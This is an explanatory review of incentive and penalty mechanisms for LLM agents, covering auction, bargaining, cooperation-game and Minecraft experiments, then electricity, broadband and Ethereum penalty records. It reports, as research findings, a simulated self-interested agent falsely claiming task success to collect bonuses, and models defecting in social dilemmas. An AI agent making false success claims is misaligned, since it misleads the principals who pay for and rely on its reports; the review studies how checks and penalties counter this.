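In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether language models report honestly when each has a private interest. They wrote auction and bargaining rules for A2A, a standard that lets agents from different developers delegate tasks to one another. A2A governs how agents exchange messages, but not whether their bids make sense.

In the auction, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy. The experimenters ran 30 auctions with each of two models.

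| Model | Bidder with the highest value won | Winner bid its exact value | Winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 |

Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the mechanism's guarantee of truthfulness depends on which model bids. The difference between the two models would not have been visible from who won alone. The smaller model bid only about 1 below its true value on average, so it seems to have bid imprecisely rather than strategically.

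The smaller model's errors did no harm because the values were far apart. If the others bid truthfully, any bid above 65 wins the item for 65. If the strongest rival had bid 85, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90 that the model could have won for 85. If the rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won the item at a loss of 5. The model's perfect efficiency may therefore not carry over to auctions where the values are closer.

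In the bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. They could reach a maximum total value of 400 if each took the good it valued more, while splitting both goods equally would give 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the models bargained in free conversation and reached a deal, they achieved 75% and 76% of the maximum. A fixed message format raised Llama 4 Scout to 84% but left Llama 3.1 8B at 76%. Adding software that rejected invalid messages raised the smaller model to 78% and made its results less variable, but the software could not make an agent look for a better trade.

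A third test came closest to a joint plan. Three agents with private costs had six rounds to agree unanimously on who would do each of five tasks. They succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the strict message format and the weakness of the model caused the failures. A centre that collects costs and chooses the assignment itself does not need this kind of agreement.

None of these agents had to carry out a task afterwards, so the tests cover honesty but not obedience.

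### Bonuses, checks and permissions

Obedience depends partly on whether the principal checks the work before paying for it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) studied this by simulating one principal and one long-lived personal agent. The agent is self-interested by design and chooses its effort with a formula that weighs payment and future prospects against the cost of effort. The simulation uses no language model. Each of the 20 runs had 3,000 tasks, and the results exclude the first 300.

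| Arrangement | Verified success | False claims, as a share of claimed successes | Net value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, no bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 5,269 |
| Bonus for every claimed success | 54.7% | 33.3% | −3,166 |
| Base budget, bonus for success, and checks | 63.2% | 14.8% | −766 |
| Full mechanism | 81.1% | 11.5% | 6,986 |

Net value is the value of successful tasks minus running costs and all payments to the agent. A bonus for claimed success left actual success almost unchanged at about 55%, because the agent could collect it by claiming success whether or not it had succeeded. The principal paid for these claims and ended with a loss.

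When the principal added checks, success rose to 63.2%, even though the agent made almost no effort, averaging below 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least part of the increase came from the simulator's formula, which gives a checked task a better chance of success at any level of effort. The principal still lost money because the base budget and bonuses it paid exceeded what the successful tasks were worth after running costs.

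The full mechanism also chose a model and a computing budget for each task and granted authority in stages. An agent starts with permission to read files and can earn permission to send messages and run code. At the highest level it can spend money, but only with approval for each action. In the simulation, an agent without the necessary authority cannot complete a task, regardless of its effort. With the full mechanism, success on the most complex tasks rose from 13.8% to 88.4%.

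Su then removed one component at a time. Removing graded authority lowered overall success from 81.1% to 66.1%. Removing checks barely changed overall success, but it raised the share of false claims from 11.5% to 13.7% and reduced net value by 8.7%. Raising the bonus by half or cutting it by a third had no clear effect on the return on resources. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the agent the means to do the work. The simulator gives the agent an intrinsic motive to work only under the full mechanism, and this motive alone would produce an effort of 0.3, so the rise in average effort to 0.56 results partly from an assumption of the model.

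A separate experiment with real models tested whether promising a bonus and threatening job loss affect how often a model succeeds. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. It either received a neutral prompt or was told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. It solved 90.0% of tasks with the neutral prompt and 86.7% with the incentive prompt, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the experimenter sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, checked every answer and allowed one retry, success reached 100% with both prompts, at more than four times the cost.

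This is weak evidence about incentives. The model already solved nearly every task in three of the four categories, so only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement. It received no payment and had no interest of its own that a bonus could outweigh. It also made almost no false claims on these tasks, which were short and had answers a program could check.

### Contracts between self-interested models

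Rewards that exist only in a prompt can change behaviour if they affect a goal the model has. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to maximise their own points in four games where each player gains by not cooperating. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game in which one player decides whether to trust another to share a return, and a pricing game in which players gain by undercutting each other.

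The experimenters used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. Without any mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. The experimenters then added one mechanism at a time:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
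- **Reputation:** players meet new partners each round and see their partners' recent games. A fuller version also shows the histories of those partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rules they know in advance.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all the players voted for the proposals they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. The players then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.

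A contract of this kind can work as a non-delivery penalty. In the experiment's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Defecting therefore gains a player 1 whatever the other does. If a contract makes every defector pay the other player 1.5, cooperating becomes the better choice in both cases. It brings 2 instead of 1.5 if the other player cooperates, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other defects.

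The table gives average scores over the four games, where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate. The last column is a calculation of what would happen if owners kept switching to the models that earned the most.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After owners switch to better-paid models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | – |
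| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. The large differences in the table therefore come from how the models handled each mechanism. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under all four, as joint shirking does in Winter's example, so nobody could have predicted from the theorem that contracts would do well.

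In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts may be easier for models to understand because they state the changed payoffs openly, whereas under a reputation system each agent has to work out what a partner's history implies. The models' reasoning partly supports this explanation, since 58% of it under the reputation systems mentioned uncertainty about the other players. The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. Tewolde warns that the experiment tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with an agreed norm for judging past behaviour might do better.

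Contracts benefited some models more than others. On a scale where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 and Claude averaged 0.56. Full cooperation gives the highest total payoff in these games, so when a model scores above 1, its partners average less than 1. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A mechanism that makes the group more cooperative could therefore leave an individual model's owner worse off.

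The models also differed in how well they drafted contracts. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the trust game, this was true of 83% of Claude's proposals but only 50% to 67% of the other models'. Only one good proposal was needed, so voting could usually make up for the bad ones.

In the stag hunt, an additional game, cooperation is the best choice if the other player also cooperates. This is close to the problem in Winter's example, where each agent needs confidence in its partner. Contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

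Enforcement was easy in this experiment. The software detected every action, so the chance of detection in the deterrence condition was 1. Every player that tried to cooperate succeeded, so none was penalized for bad luck. The penalties were always collected, because the software transferred points without fail and no player ran out of points. Most of these models respond to penalties under such conditions, but the results don't show how they respond when a penalty is uncertain or can't be collected.

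### Mediators that models may decline to use

A mediator that acts for agents removes the need for obedience only if the agents delegate to it. Tewolde and colleagues report running the first experiment in which language models could use such a mediator. With mediation, both versions of Gemini and Claude scored between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen3-30B 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24.

Delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning proposal was good. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that delegating was the dominant choice and still picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Even if delegating is never worse than acting directly, agents are protected only if they choose to delegate.

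After a calculation shifted the population toward higher-earning models, mediation scored 1.00, largely because models that used mediators badly had lost most of their share. Owners in a real market may switch less readily, either because a weaker model is cheap or because they cannot tell that it is losing them money.

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose mediating the owners' choice of agents as well. In one of their examples, which uses assumed rather than experimental payoffs, two owners each choose a cheap or an expensive model for a bargaining agent. The second owner can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Both owners choose the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If both had chosen the expensive model without the tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23.

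If a platform banned the tool, both owners would still choose the cheap model, but they would get 4.62 and 3.85. The ban would raise their total from 7.80 to 8.47 but leave the second owner slightly worse off, giving that owner a reason to oppose it. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that banning legitimate tools can discourage innovation or lead owners to evade the rule. They also apply their approach to data from bargaining between language models.

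### Commitments between agents with a shared goal

In CoopEval, cooperating meant choosing an action from a short list. A joint plan also needs parts that fit together, and agents can get this wrong even when none of them wants to default. Zhu and colleagues designed GenCoord for this problem. They tested it in two-agent Minecraft teams, using a small Qwen model trained for the purpose and a larger DeepSeek model that they only prompted. The agents had different information but a common goal, and neither could gain at the other's expense.

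The protocol turns a proposal into completed work in the following steps:

1. The sender writes a message with two parts, the steps it will perform itself and the steps it asks its partner to perform afterwards. For example, it will hand over planks, and its partner should make a crafting table and put it in the order chest.
2. The receiver works out its own steps from the request and what it knows.
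3. Software compares the two sets of steps. They must agree on who hands over what, and no step may depend on itself through a circle of other steps. If they match, the agents have formed a commitment.
4. The sender makes the delivery. The receiver's duty begins only when software finds the planks in its inventory, and the software later checks that the table is in the chest.

One variant is for cases where the receiver has information that affects the division of work. The receiver can accept the proposal, reject it or make a counteroffer. For example, it might ask the sender to make the table first and hand that over instead of the planks. The sender then revises its proposal, and the software checks the revision against the counteroffer.

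Zhu and colleagues used Minecraft to compare commitments covering several steps with commitments covering only the next one. On types of task not seen in training, the longer commitments raised the success rate from 91.3% to 98.1% and reduced the average number of decisions from 2.91 to 1.98. The models trained for single steps had seen more examples, so a lack of training does not explain their worse results. But nothing in the Minecraft worlds changed unexpectedly, and the experiment did not measure what is lost when a long commitment has to be revised because circumstances change.

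Agents succeeded about as often with the protocol as with ordinary conversation. The small models completed all 128 tasks in the main comparison with either method, and DeepSeek completed all 768 trials with the protocol and 766 with conversation. The protocol's main benefit was speed, since it cut the time the small models took to agree by 68%. Similar success rates are to be expected when agents share a goal, because they have no reason to break an informal agreement. Agents with conflicting interests might gain more from the protocol's checks on delivery, but the experiment did not include such agents.

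A complete request also leaves the receiver with little to decide. Ordinary software could turn the request into actions without another language-model call, and it formed the same commitments as a model did. If the receiver had a different owner, however, someone would still have to decide whether the work was worth accepting.

The most useful result for designing penalties concerns commitments that were wrong from the start. When the experimenters gave DeepSeek altered feedback that led it to divide the work incorrectly, the agents fulfilled all 403 of their commitments but solved none of the 480 tasks. With the correct feedback, they solved 419 of 480.

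Similar errors occurred when models had to work out the right assignment from a written description. Of 2,198 tasks that failed after the agents had committed, 2,181 failed because the agents faithfully carried out the wrong assignment, and 17 failed during execution. A penalty for non-delivery would not have applied in more than 99% of these failures. Making agents liable for the final result would have given them a reason to question a bad assignment, but it would also have exposed them to the risk of their partners' mistakes.

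### Deposits and penalties

Experiments in which language-model agents risk a deposit or a fine for undelivered work are hard to find. The contract payments in CoopEval come closest, because a model that broke the agreed terms could lose points to the others. Most other work on deposits for these agents either describes a design or tests several mechanisms together.

*AgentCity* (2026) contains a smart contract for joint plans that records which steps must come before others, whether each step is waiting, complete or failed, and how much each agent has staked on each step. Separate stakes for each step would let a centre demand a larger deposit where failure would waste more of the other agents' work.

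*TRUST* (2025) proposes deposits for a network in which people, ordinary programs and language models audit the reasoning of language models. A human reviewer who votes incorrectly may lose part of a deposit, and reviewers with a poor record face a higher risk of losing it. However, the analysis of incentives leaves out the language-model reviewers, assuming that they are always correct because others can verify their work. It therefore offers no evidence on whether a deposit would change what a model does.

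*DART* (2026) tests reputation, rewards and penalties together over 150 rounds of tasks. After each task, the system verifies the result, distributes rewards and updates the agents' records. The full system completed 93.3% of tasks, compared with 89.1% for a version that assigned tasks by capability alone. The difference could come from the penalties, the rewards, or giving more work to agents with good records.

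In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 agents to smart contracts for 50 rounds and adjusted the agents' reputations and rewards according to their performance. Task completion improved over time. But the system also used reputation to decide which agent got each task, so completion could have risen even if no agent had changed its behaviour.

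*Contracting for LLM Delegation* isolates the effect of payment more cleanly, but its agents are simulated. The paper uses language models' results on mathematics and general-knowledge questions to estimate how additional computation improves answers. Two learning programs then play the buyer, which chooses how much to pay for results, and the agent, which chooses which model to run and how much computation to use. Both try different options, repeat the ones that paid best, and settle close to the equilibrium the theory predicts. Because the programs are designed to learn from payoffs, the result shows that agents can find the equilibrium by trial and error if they respond to payoffs in this way.

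Researchers could test how real models respond to penalties by making a small change to CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma: fining agents for defecting. They could vary the fine and the chance that the software detects a defection, then check whether the models start to cooperate where the deterrence condition predicts. They could also make some honest attempts to cooperate fail at random, to see whether a fine that deters defection also drives away agents that would otherwise have tried to cooperate.

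## Records of markets that charge for non-delivery

For years, some markets have charged companies that fail to deliver what they committed to. Detailed public records of the results are available for an electricity market, a government broadband auction and a blockchain. In these records, companies dispute the blame, go bankrupt or negotiate smaller penalties, which the agents in the experiments could not do.

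### A power market in a winter storm

PJM Interconnection runs the electricity grid and wholesale power market in a region that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois. In its *capacity market*, suppliers (mostly power plants) are paid for committing to deliver electricity in an emergency. The grid works like a joint plan because total supply has to match demand at every moment and no single plant can meet that demand alone.

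PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes several ways that PJM checks suppliers' ability to deliver. PJM first calculates how much capacity each plant may sell, as a share of its rated output. Before each winter, owners confirm that they have completed a cold-weather checklist. In late 2022, the owners of 1,313 of 1,402 generating units, which together had 99% of the capacity, did so. PJM recommended a trial run for units that had been idle for weeks, but did not require one.

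Winter Storm Elliott hit the region on 23 and 24 December 2022. The American Public Power Association reported that at one point 47,000 megawatts (MW), almost a quarter of the region's generating capacity, was unexpectedly out of service. Gas-fired plants made up about half of the committed capacity but caused 72% of the shortfall. Among units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5% had an unplanned outage. PJM concluded that it should consider making the trial run compulsory. However, units that seldom run may also be older or harder to start, so the 70.5% figure does not show how many failures a trial run would have prevented.

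PJM charges suppliers for each five-minute interval of an emergency in which they deliver less than they should. The rate for each missing megawatt is

(yearly net cost of a new plant per MW) / (30 hours × 12 intervals).

A supplier that delivered nothing for 30 hours of emergencies would therefore owe the full yearly cost of a new plant. In 2022, the region-wide rate was $250.69 per interval, or about $3,000 for each missing megawatt-hour. The charge is capped each year at one and a half times the yearly cost of a new plant, and a supplier would reach that cap after delivering nothing for about 45 hours of emergencies.

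The emergency lasted 277 intervals, or about 23 hours. PJM did not need every supplier's full commitment, so it expected generators to deliver an average of 82% of what they had committed. The unexcused shortfall still peaked at an hourly average of 35,907 MW on the morning of 24 December. PJM charged about 750 suppliers a total of $1.80 billion, or 83% of their capacity payments for the year, and none reached the cap.

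Such charges deter false claims only if emergencies happen often enough. *Asset Participation and Aggregation in Incentive-Based Demand Response Programs* (Agwan, Spanos and Poolla, 2021) gives a version of the deterrence condition for customers that promise to cut their electricity use when called on. A customer that cannot make any cut expects to lose money only if its payment is less than the penalty multiplied by the chance of a call. If the payment is 10 and the penalty is 50, an empty promise is profitable whenever the chance of a call is below 20%. PJM introduced its charges in 2016 but first used them on a large scale in this storm, so suppliers had little experience to estimate the chance of a call from.

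### Disputed blame and reduced penalties

PJM excuses a supplier's failure to deliver only if PJM had approved the outage in advance for planned work or maintenance, or had itself left the supplier unscheduled or told it to produce less. It does not consider whether a breakdown resulted from neglect or bad luck. PJM therefore doesn't have to distinguish refusal from accident, but suppliers must pay for failures they could not prevent. Solar plants, for example, accounted for a larger share of the shortfall than of committed capacity, because most of the emergency fell in hours with little sunlight.

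Suppliers still disputed who was to blame under the strict rule, and filed 15 complaints against PJM with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the market. According to FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023), they argued that PJM had misjudged demand, had not followed the proper procedure before declaring emergencies, and had penalised plants that it never told to run. According to PJM's own report, its demand forecast for 23 December, made the evening before, was about 7,700 MW too low.

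The parties settled most of these arguments without a ruling. The settlement cut the charges by 31.7%, from about $1.8 billion to an estimated $1.25 billion, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM (2023) admitted no wrongdoing. FERC, which had earlier argued that a settlement was better than years of litigation, approved it in December 2023 and said that its approval set no precedent on the disputed questions. The record therefore shows the terms the parties would accept but does not establish who was responsible for the failures.

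The cut also reduced bonuses for suppliers that had done more than PJM expected, because PJM pays those bonuses from the charges. A group called Chief Companies objected that it would lose part of its bonus. FERC refused to let it join the case because it had stayed out until the others had reached an agreement. Constellation and Vistra, which were also due large bonuses, at first opposed settlement talks. Constellation later supported the agreement, and Vistra did not oppose it.

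A penalty deters suppliers less if they expect it to be renegotiated. A supplier that expects another cut of 31.7% will treat a charge of 50 as a charge of about 34, so in the earlier example an empty promise is profitable up to a 29% chance of an emergency instead of 20%. In July 2023, FERC also accepted PJM's proposal to narrow the definition of the emergencies that trigger charges. Rarer charges reduce the risk to honest suppliers, but they also lower the expected penalty for unreliable promises.

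Some suppliers could not pay at all. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2023) allowed suppliers to spread the storm charges over nine monthly bills, with interest. The settlement encouraged suppliers to pay the reduced amount by making any that failed to do so liable for the original charge. But the threat of a larger debt has little effect on a company that is already insolvent. Utility Dive reported that the settlement excluded bankruptcy cases that had already begun, including those of Lincoln Power and EFS Parlin Holdings.

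PJM lets companies that arrange their own capacity outside the auction commit extra capacity for the following year instead of paying money for a shortfall. For a shortfall of 1,000 MW in one interval, a company would either pay $250,690 at the region-wide rate or commit an extra 1.4 MW. This works only if the company will still be in the market a year later.

### Broadband bids from companies that could not build

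The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund was a US government programme to bring broadband to rural areas. In a 2020 auction, companies bid for the subsidy they would need to build and run networks, and the winners tentatively received $9.2 billion over ten years. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did a lighter check before the auction and reviewed the winners' full applications only afterwards, so companies could win areas before showing they could serve them.

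A winner was in default if it missed a deadline, withdrew, or turned out to be unqualified (FCC, 2022). The rules therefore treat inability and refusal alike, as Zhang and de Weerdt do. Telecompetitor's *RDOF Defaults Keep Coming* reported that the review led the FCC to reject more than a third of the winning bids by value. Wavelength defaulted on 12,418 locations in Arizona because it could not show that it had the necessary finances, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Concludes Review of Rural Digital Opportunity Applications with More Defaults* (2023).

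The total kept growing after the review. By 2025, companies had defaulted on $3.3 billion of the $9.2 billion, and 1.9 million of about 5.2 million eligible locations were no longer due to receive service, according to a Benton Institute study that Fierce Network described. Three bidders, LTD Broadband, SpaceX and Starry, accounted for nearly $2.5 billion of an earlier estimate of just over $2.8 billion in defaults, according to Broadband Breakfast's *What Happens to the Estimated $2.8 Billion in RDOF Defaults?*

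The basic penalty was $3,000 for each *census block group*, a small area used for population counts. The FCC capped penalties at 15% of the subsidy the company had won for the areas in default. AB Indiana, for example, had won $614,532.50 for the area on which it defaulted (FCC, 2023). The cap was therefore $92,179.88, but the basic penalty was only $3,000, about 0.5% of the subsidy.

With a penalty that small, a bid is a cheap option on the subsidy. Suppose a company would earn a profit of a tenth of this subsidy, $61,453, if the FCC approved it, and would pay $3,000 otherwise. Ignoring the cost of applying, the company gains by bidding if its chance of approval is above

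3,000 / (3,000 + 61,453) = 4.7%.

If the penalty were equal to the cap, the company would need a 60% chance of delivering. The small penalty gave companies that doubted their own ability little reason to stay out. This doesn't prove that any particular bidder had such doubts, since a company can also bid because it sincerely overestimates what it can build.

The FCC's first round of enforcement proposed $4.35 million in fines against 73 companies, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC proposes fines for RDOF abandonment*. In the second, the FCC (2023) proposed $8,778,527.39 against 22 bidders, whose defaults affected an estimated 293,128 locations. That is about $30 per location. The companies could still contest the proposed fines.

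The FCC did not penalise 85 winners for defaulting on 5,089 census blocks, because it had decided that those areas did not need the subsidised networks. But it refused a general amnesty, finding "no demonstrated need for broad relief", as Community Networks' *FCC Rejects Broader Relief For Growing List Of RDOF Defaulters* reported.

The review saved much of the subsidy because the FCC did not pay the companies it rejected. But rural households still lost the two years between the auction and the end of the review. According to the FCC, the defaults also kept new investment out of the affected areas. A check after the award can therefore protect the centre's money without reducing the delay to the plan.

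### Deposits that software seizes

The Ethereum blockchain relies on *validators*, computers that propose new blocks of transactions and vote on others' blocks. Owners must deposit ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, normally 32 ETH for each validator, but do not have to pass a test. The software can take some of this deposit.

An Ethereum validator that goes offline and misses its turn pays only a small penalty. Ethereum reserves its severe penalty, *slashing*, for validators that sign two different blocks for the same time slot or cast conflicting votes. Slashing takes part of the deposit and removes the validator from the network. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) explains that being offline is unlikely to be malicious, whereas contradictory signatures could endanger the whole system. The signatures themselves prove the offence, so no judge has to decide what happened,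 and any validator can submit them for a reward.

Slashing is rare. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 cases from the system's start in December 2020 to 15 May 2023, 230 for conflicting votes and 18 for conflicting blocks. By February 2024, 414 of about 1,174,000 validators, or 0.035%, had been slashed, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*.

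Consensys, which runs validators for customers, writes that as far as it knows, every slashing resulted from an operating error, not intentional misconduct. The largest recent incident, in which Ethereum slashed about 40 validators on 10 September 2025, fits this account. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event* (2025) blamed the operators and found no fault in the software they used. Unlock Blockchain put the number at 39 and the loss at about 0.3 ETH each, then roughly $1,300. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* counted 40 and traced most of them to one company, Ankr.

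Ethereum's designers meant slashing to deter attacks, but in practice it has mostly charged people for mistakes. They limited the harm by making the penalty depend on how many validators offend at about the same time. Upgrading Ethereum's *Technical Overview* describes a second charge, 18 days after the first, that depends on the total deposits slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. An isolated mistake therefore costs little, while a coordinated attack could cost the attackers everything they deposited.

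PJM's rate, by contrast, is the same whether one plant fails or a hundred do. Simultaneous failures do the most damage in both systems, but they do not always involve a conspiracy. The cold disabled many gas plants at once, and one company's error can affect dozens of validators. A penalty that rises with the number of failures would deter attackers but also fall hardest on honest operators that share a supplier or software.

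### Failures without a comparison group

These records do not show how many participants would have failed to deliver without a penalty. Almost a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was out of service at the worst point of the storm, but the share might have been larger without the charges. Comparing the storm with a cold spell before 2016 would not isolate the effect of the charges, because the weather, the mix of plants and the gas supply also changed.

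A simple comparison can be misleading, as with PJM's reserves. PJM pays some suppliers to keep extra power ready for delivery within ten minutes. Those that do not respond have to refund the price of the missing reserves for a period before the call. In October and November 2022, this price was at or near zero, so failing to deliver cost a supplier almost nothing. From October 2022, excluding the storm, suppliers delivered on average only 49.8% of their assigned reserves when called. This fits the deterrence condition, which requires a penalty at least as large as the gain from not acting. During the storm, however, the price rose sharply, and PJM called on the reserves five times.

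| Start of call | Assigned reserves delivered | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 10:14 | 86.4% | $8,332 |
| 23 December, 16:17 | 51.2% | $55,156 |
| 24 December, 00:05 | 52.6% | $866,580 |
| 24 December, 02:23 | 32.1% | $384,402 |
| 24 December, 04:23 | 16.8% | $437,699 |

Suppliers delivered the most when the penalty was lowest, probably because the storm disabled equipment and raised prices at the same time. A higher penalty cannot get a frozen plant running again within an hour. This table alone therefore does not show that penalties make suppliers less reliable.

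Ethereum's low slashing rate is also hard to interpret. The threat of slashing may deter attacks, or few owners may want to attack a system in which they have invested. A comparison with Solana, another blockchain, doesn't settle the question. Helius, a company that provides services for Solana, describes a system in which participants would have to agree among themselves to restart the network and take an offender's deposit, which they had never done. The absence of penalties therefore doesn't show that nobody broke Solana's rules.

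The records also leave out participants deterred by a penalty. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) points out that slashing is a risk even for honest validators, so stricter rules may keep some of them from joining and make the network less secure. To set the right penalty, a designer would need to know how strongly it affects participation, and a count of slashed validators doesn't measure that.

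Data from real demand-response programmes are scarce and often confidential, so Agwan and colleagues could not test their model on them. Instead, they used records of ordinary electricity use to estimate what office buildings could deliver.

### Registries of AI agents

Registries of AI agents mostly help the centre find an agent that seems able to do the job, before any commitment. *Internet of Agents* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs for networks of such agents. Typically, an agent registers with a gateway, a program that manages one part of the network, and the gateway announces the agent's capabilities to other gateways. When a request arrives, the gateway searches its registry, ranks the candidates and returns the best matches. It can also restrict access and run automated checks on what agents offer.

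This listing plays the same role as a winning bid in the broadband auction before the FCC's review. If the checks do not test the claimed ability, the centre must rely on the agent's word, which Gao and colleagues describe as the usual practice.

Reputation can supplement a listing once an agent has a history, but Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that an agent's record on one kind of task may be a poor guide to its performance on another. PJM's records show a similar problem. In its planning studies, PJM assumed that shortages would come at peak demand, usually in summer, but plants that were dependable on hot afternoons could still fail on a freezing night.

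Designs for escrow and deposits, such as the standard proposed in *Quantifying Trust*, go further than a listing because they give an agent something to lose. But a proposal provides no data on actual disputes. To produce evidence like PJM's, a marketplace would have to publish how many jobs agents accepted, how many they left undone, how many of those failures the parties disputed, how much money it withheld or seized, and how often it later gave money back.

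### Agents that can be copied

A power plant cannot move or change its name, so PJM could spread its charges over nine months and still find most of the companies that owed them. The owner of an AI agent can shut it down after a default and register a copy under a new name, which makes the debt hard to collect unless the marketplace can identify the owner. Ethereum's method handles copies better because each validator needs its own deposit, so someone has to fund a new deposit for every copy.

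Low penalties for non-delivery are also more dangerous when agents can be copied cheaply. A broadband company needs staff to prepare each application, but an agent's owner could have thousands of copies bid for jobs at almost no cost. If the penalty were flat and as small as the FCC's, a bid with a 5% chance of success could be profitable, and the centre would receive mostly bids that were going to fail. A deposit proportional to each job's value would make this strategy expensive. Testing agents before the award would also help, and for many software tasks it would take far less time than reviewing a broadband company's engineering plans and accounts.

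Copying also helps the centre. If it notices a failure early, it can often start another agent within minutes, whereas rural households waited years. The penalty then needs to cover only the delay and the other agents' wasted work. But if the first agent failed because of a fault in its model, a copy will probably fail for the same reason, just as a second gas plant doesn't help if both plants depend on the same frozen pipeline.

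Agwan and colleagues' work on pooled commitments gives a way to measure how much pooling reduces risk. Suppose two customers' possible cuts in consumption each have a standard deviation of 10. Their total has a standard deviation of about 14 if the cuts vary independently, but 20 if they always rise and fall together, in which case pooling does not reduce the risk. An owner that backs a commitment with ten copies of one model may therefore be taking nearly the same risk as with a single agent.

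A charge that rises with simultaneous failures, like Ethereum's, would give owners a reason to use different models. It would also penalise owners who could not have known about a shared fault, and they could blame the company that made the model. Other owners could blame the centre, as PJM's suppliers did, for giving their agents wrong information or assigning work too late. Copying an agent would not settle these disputes, but a complete log of the centre's instructions would give both sides better evidence than PJM and its suppliers had after the storm.
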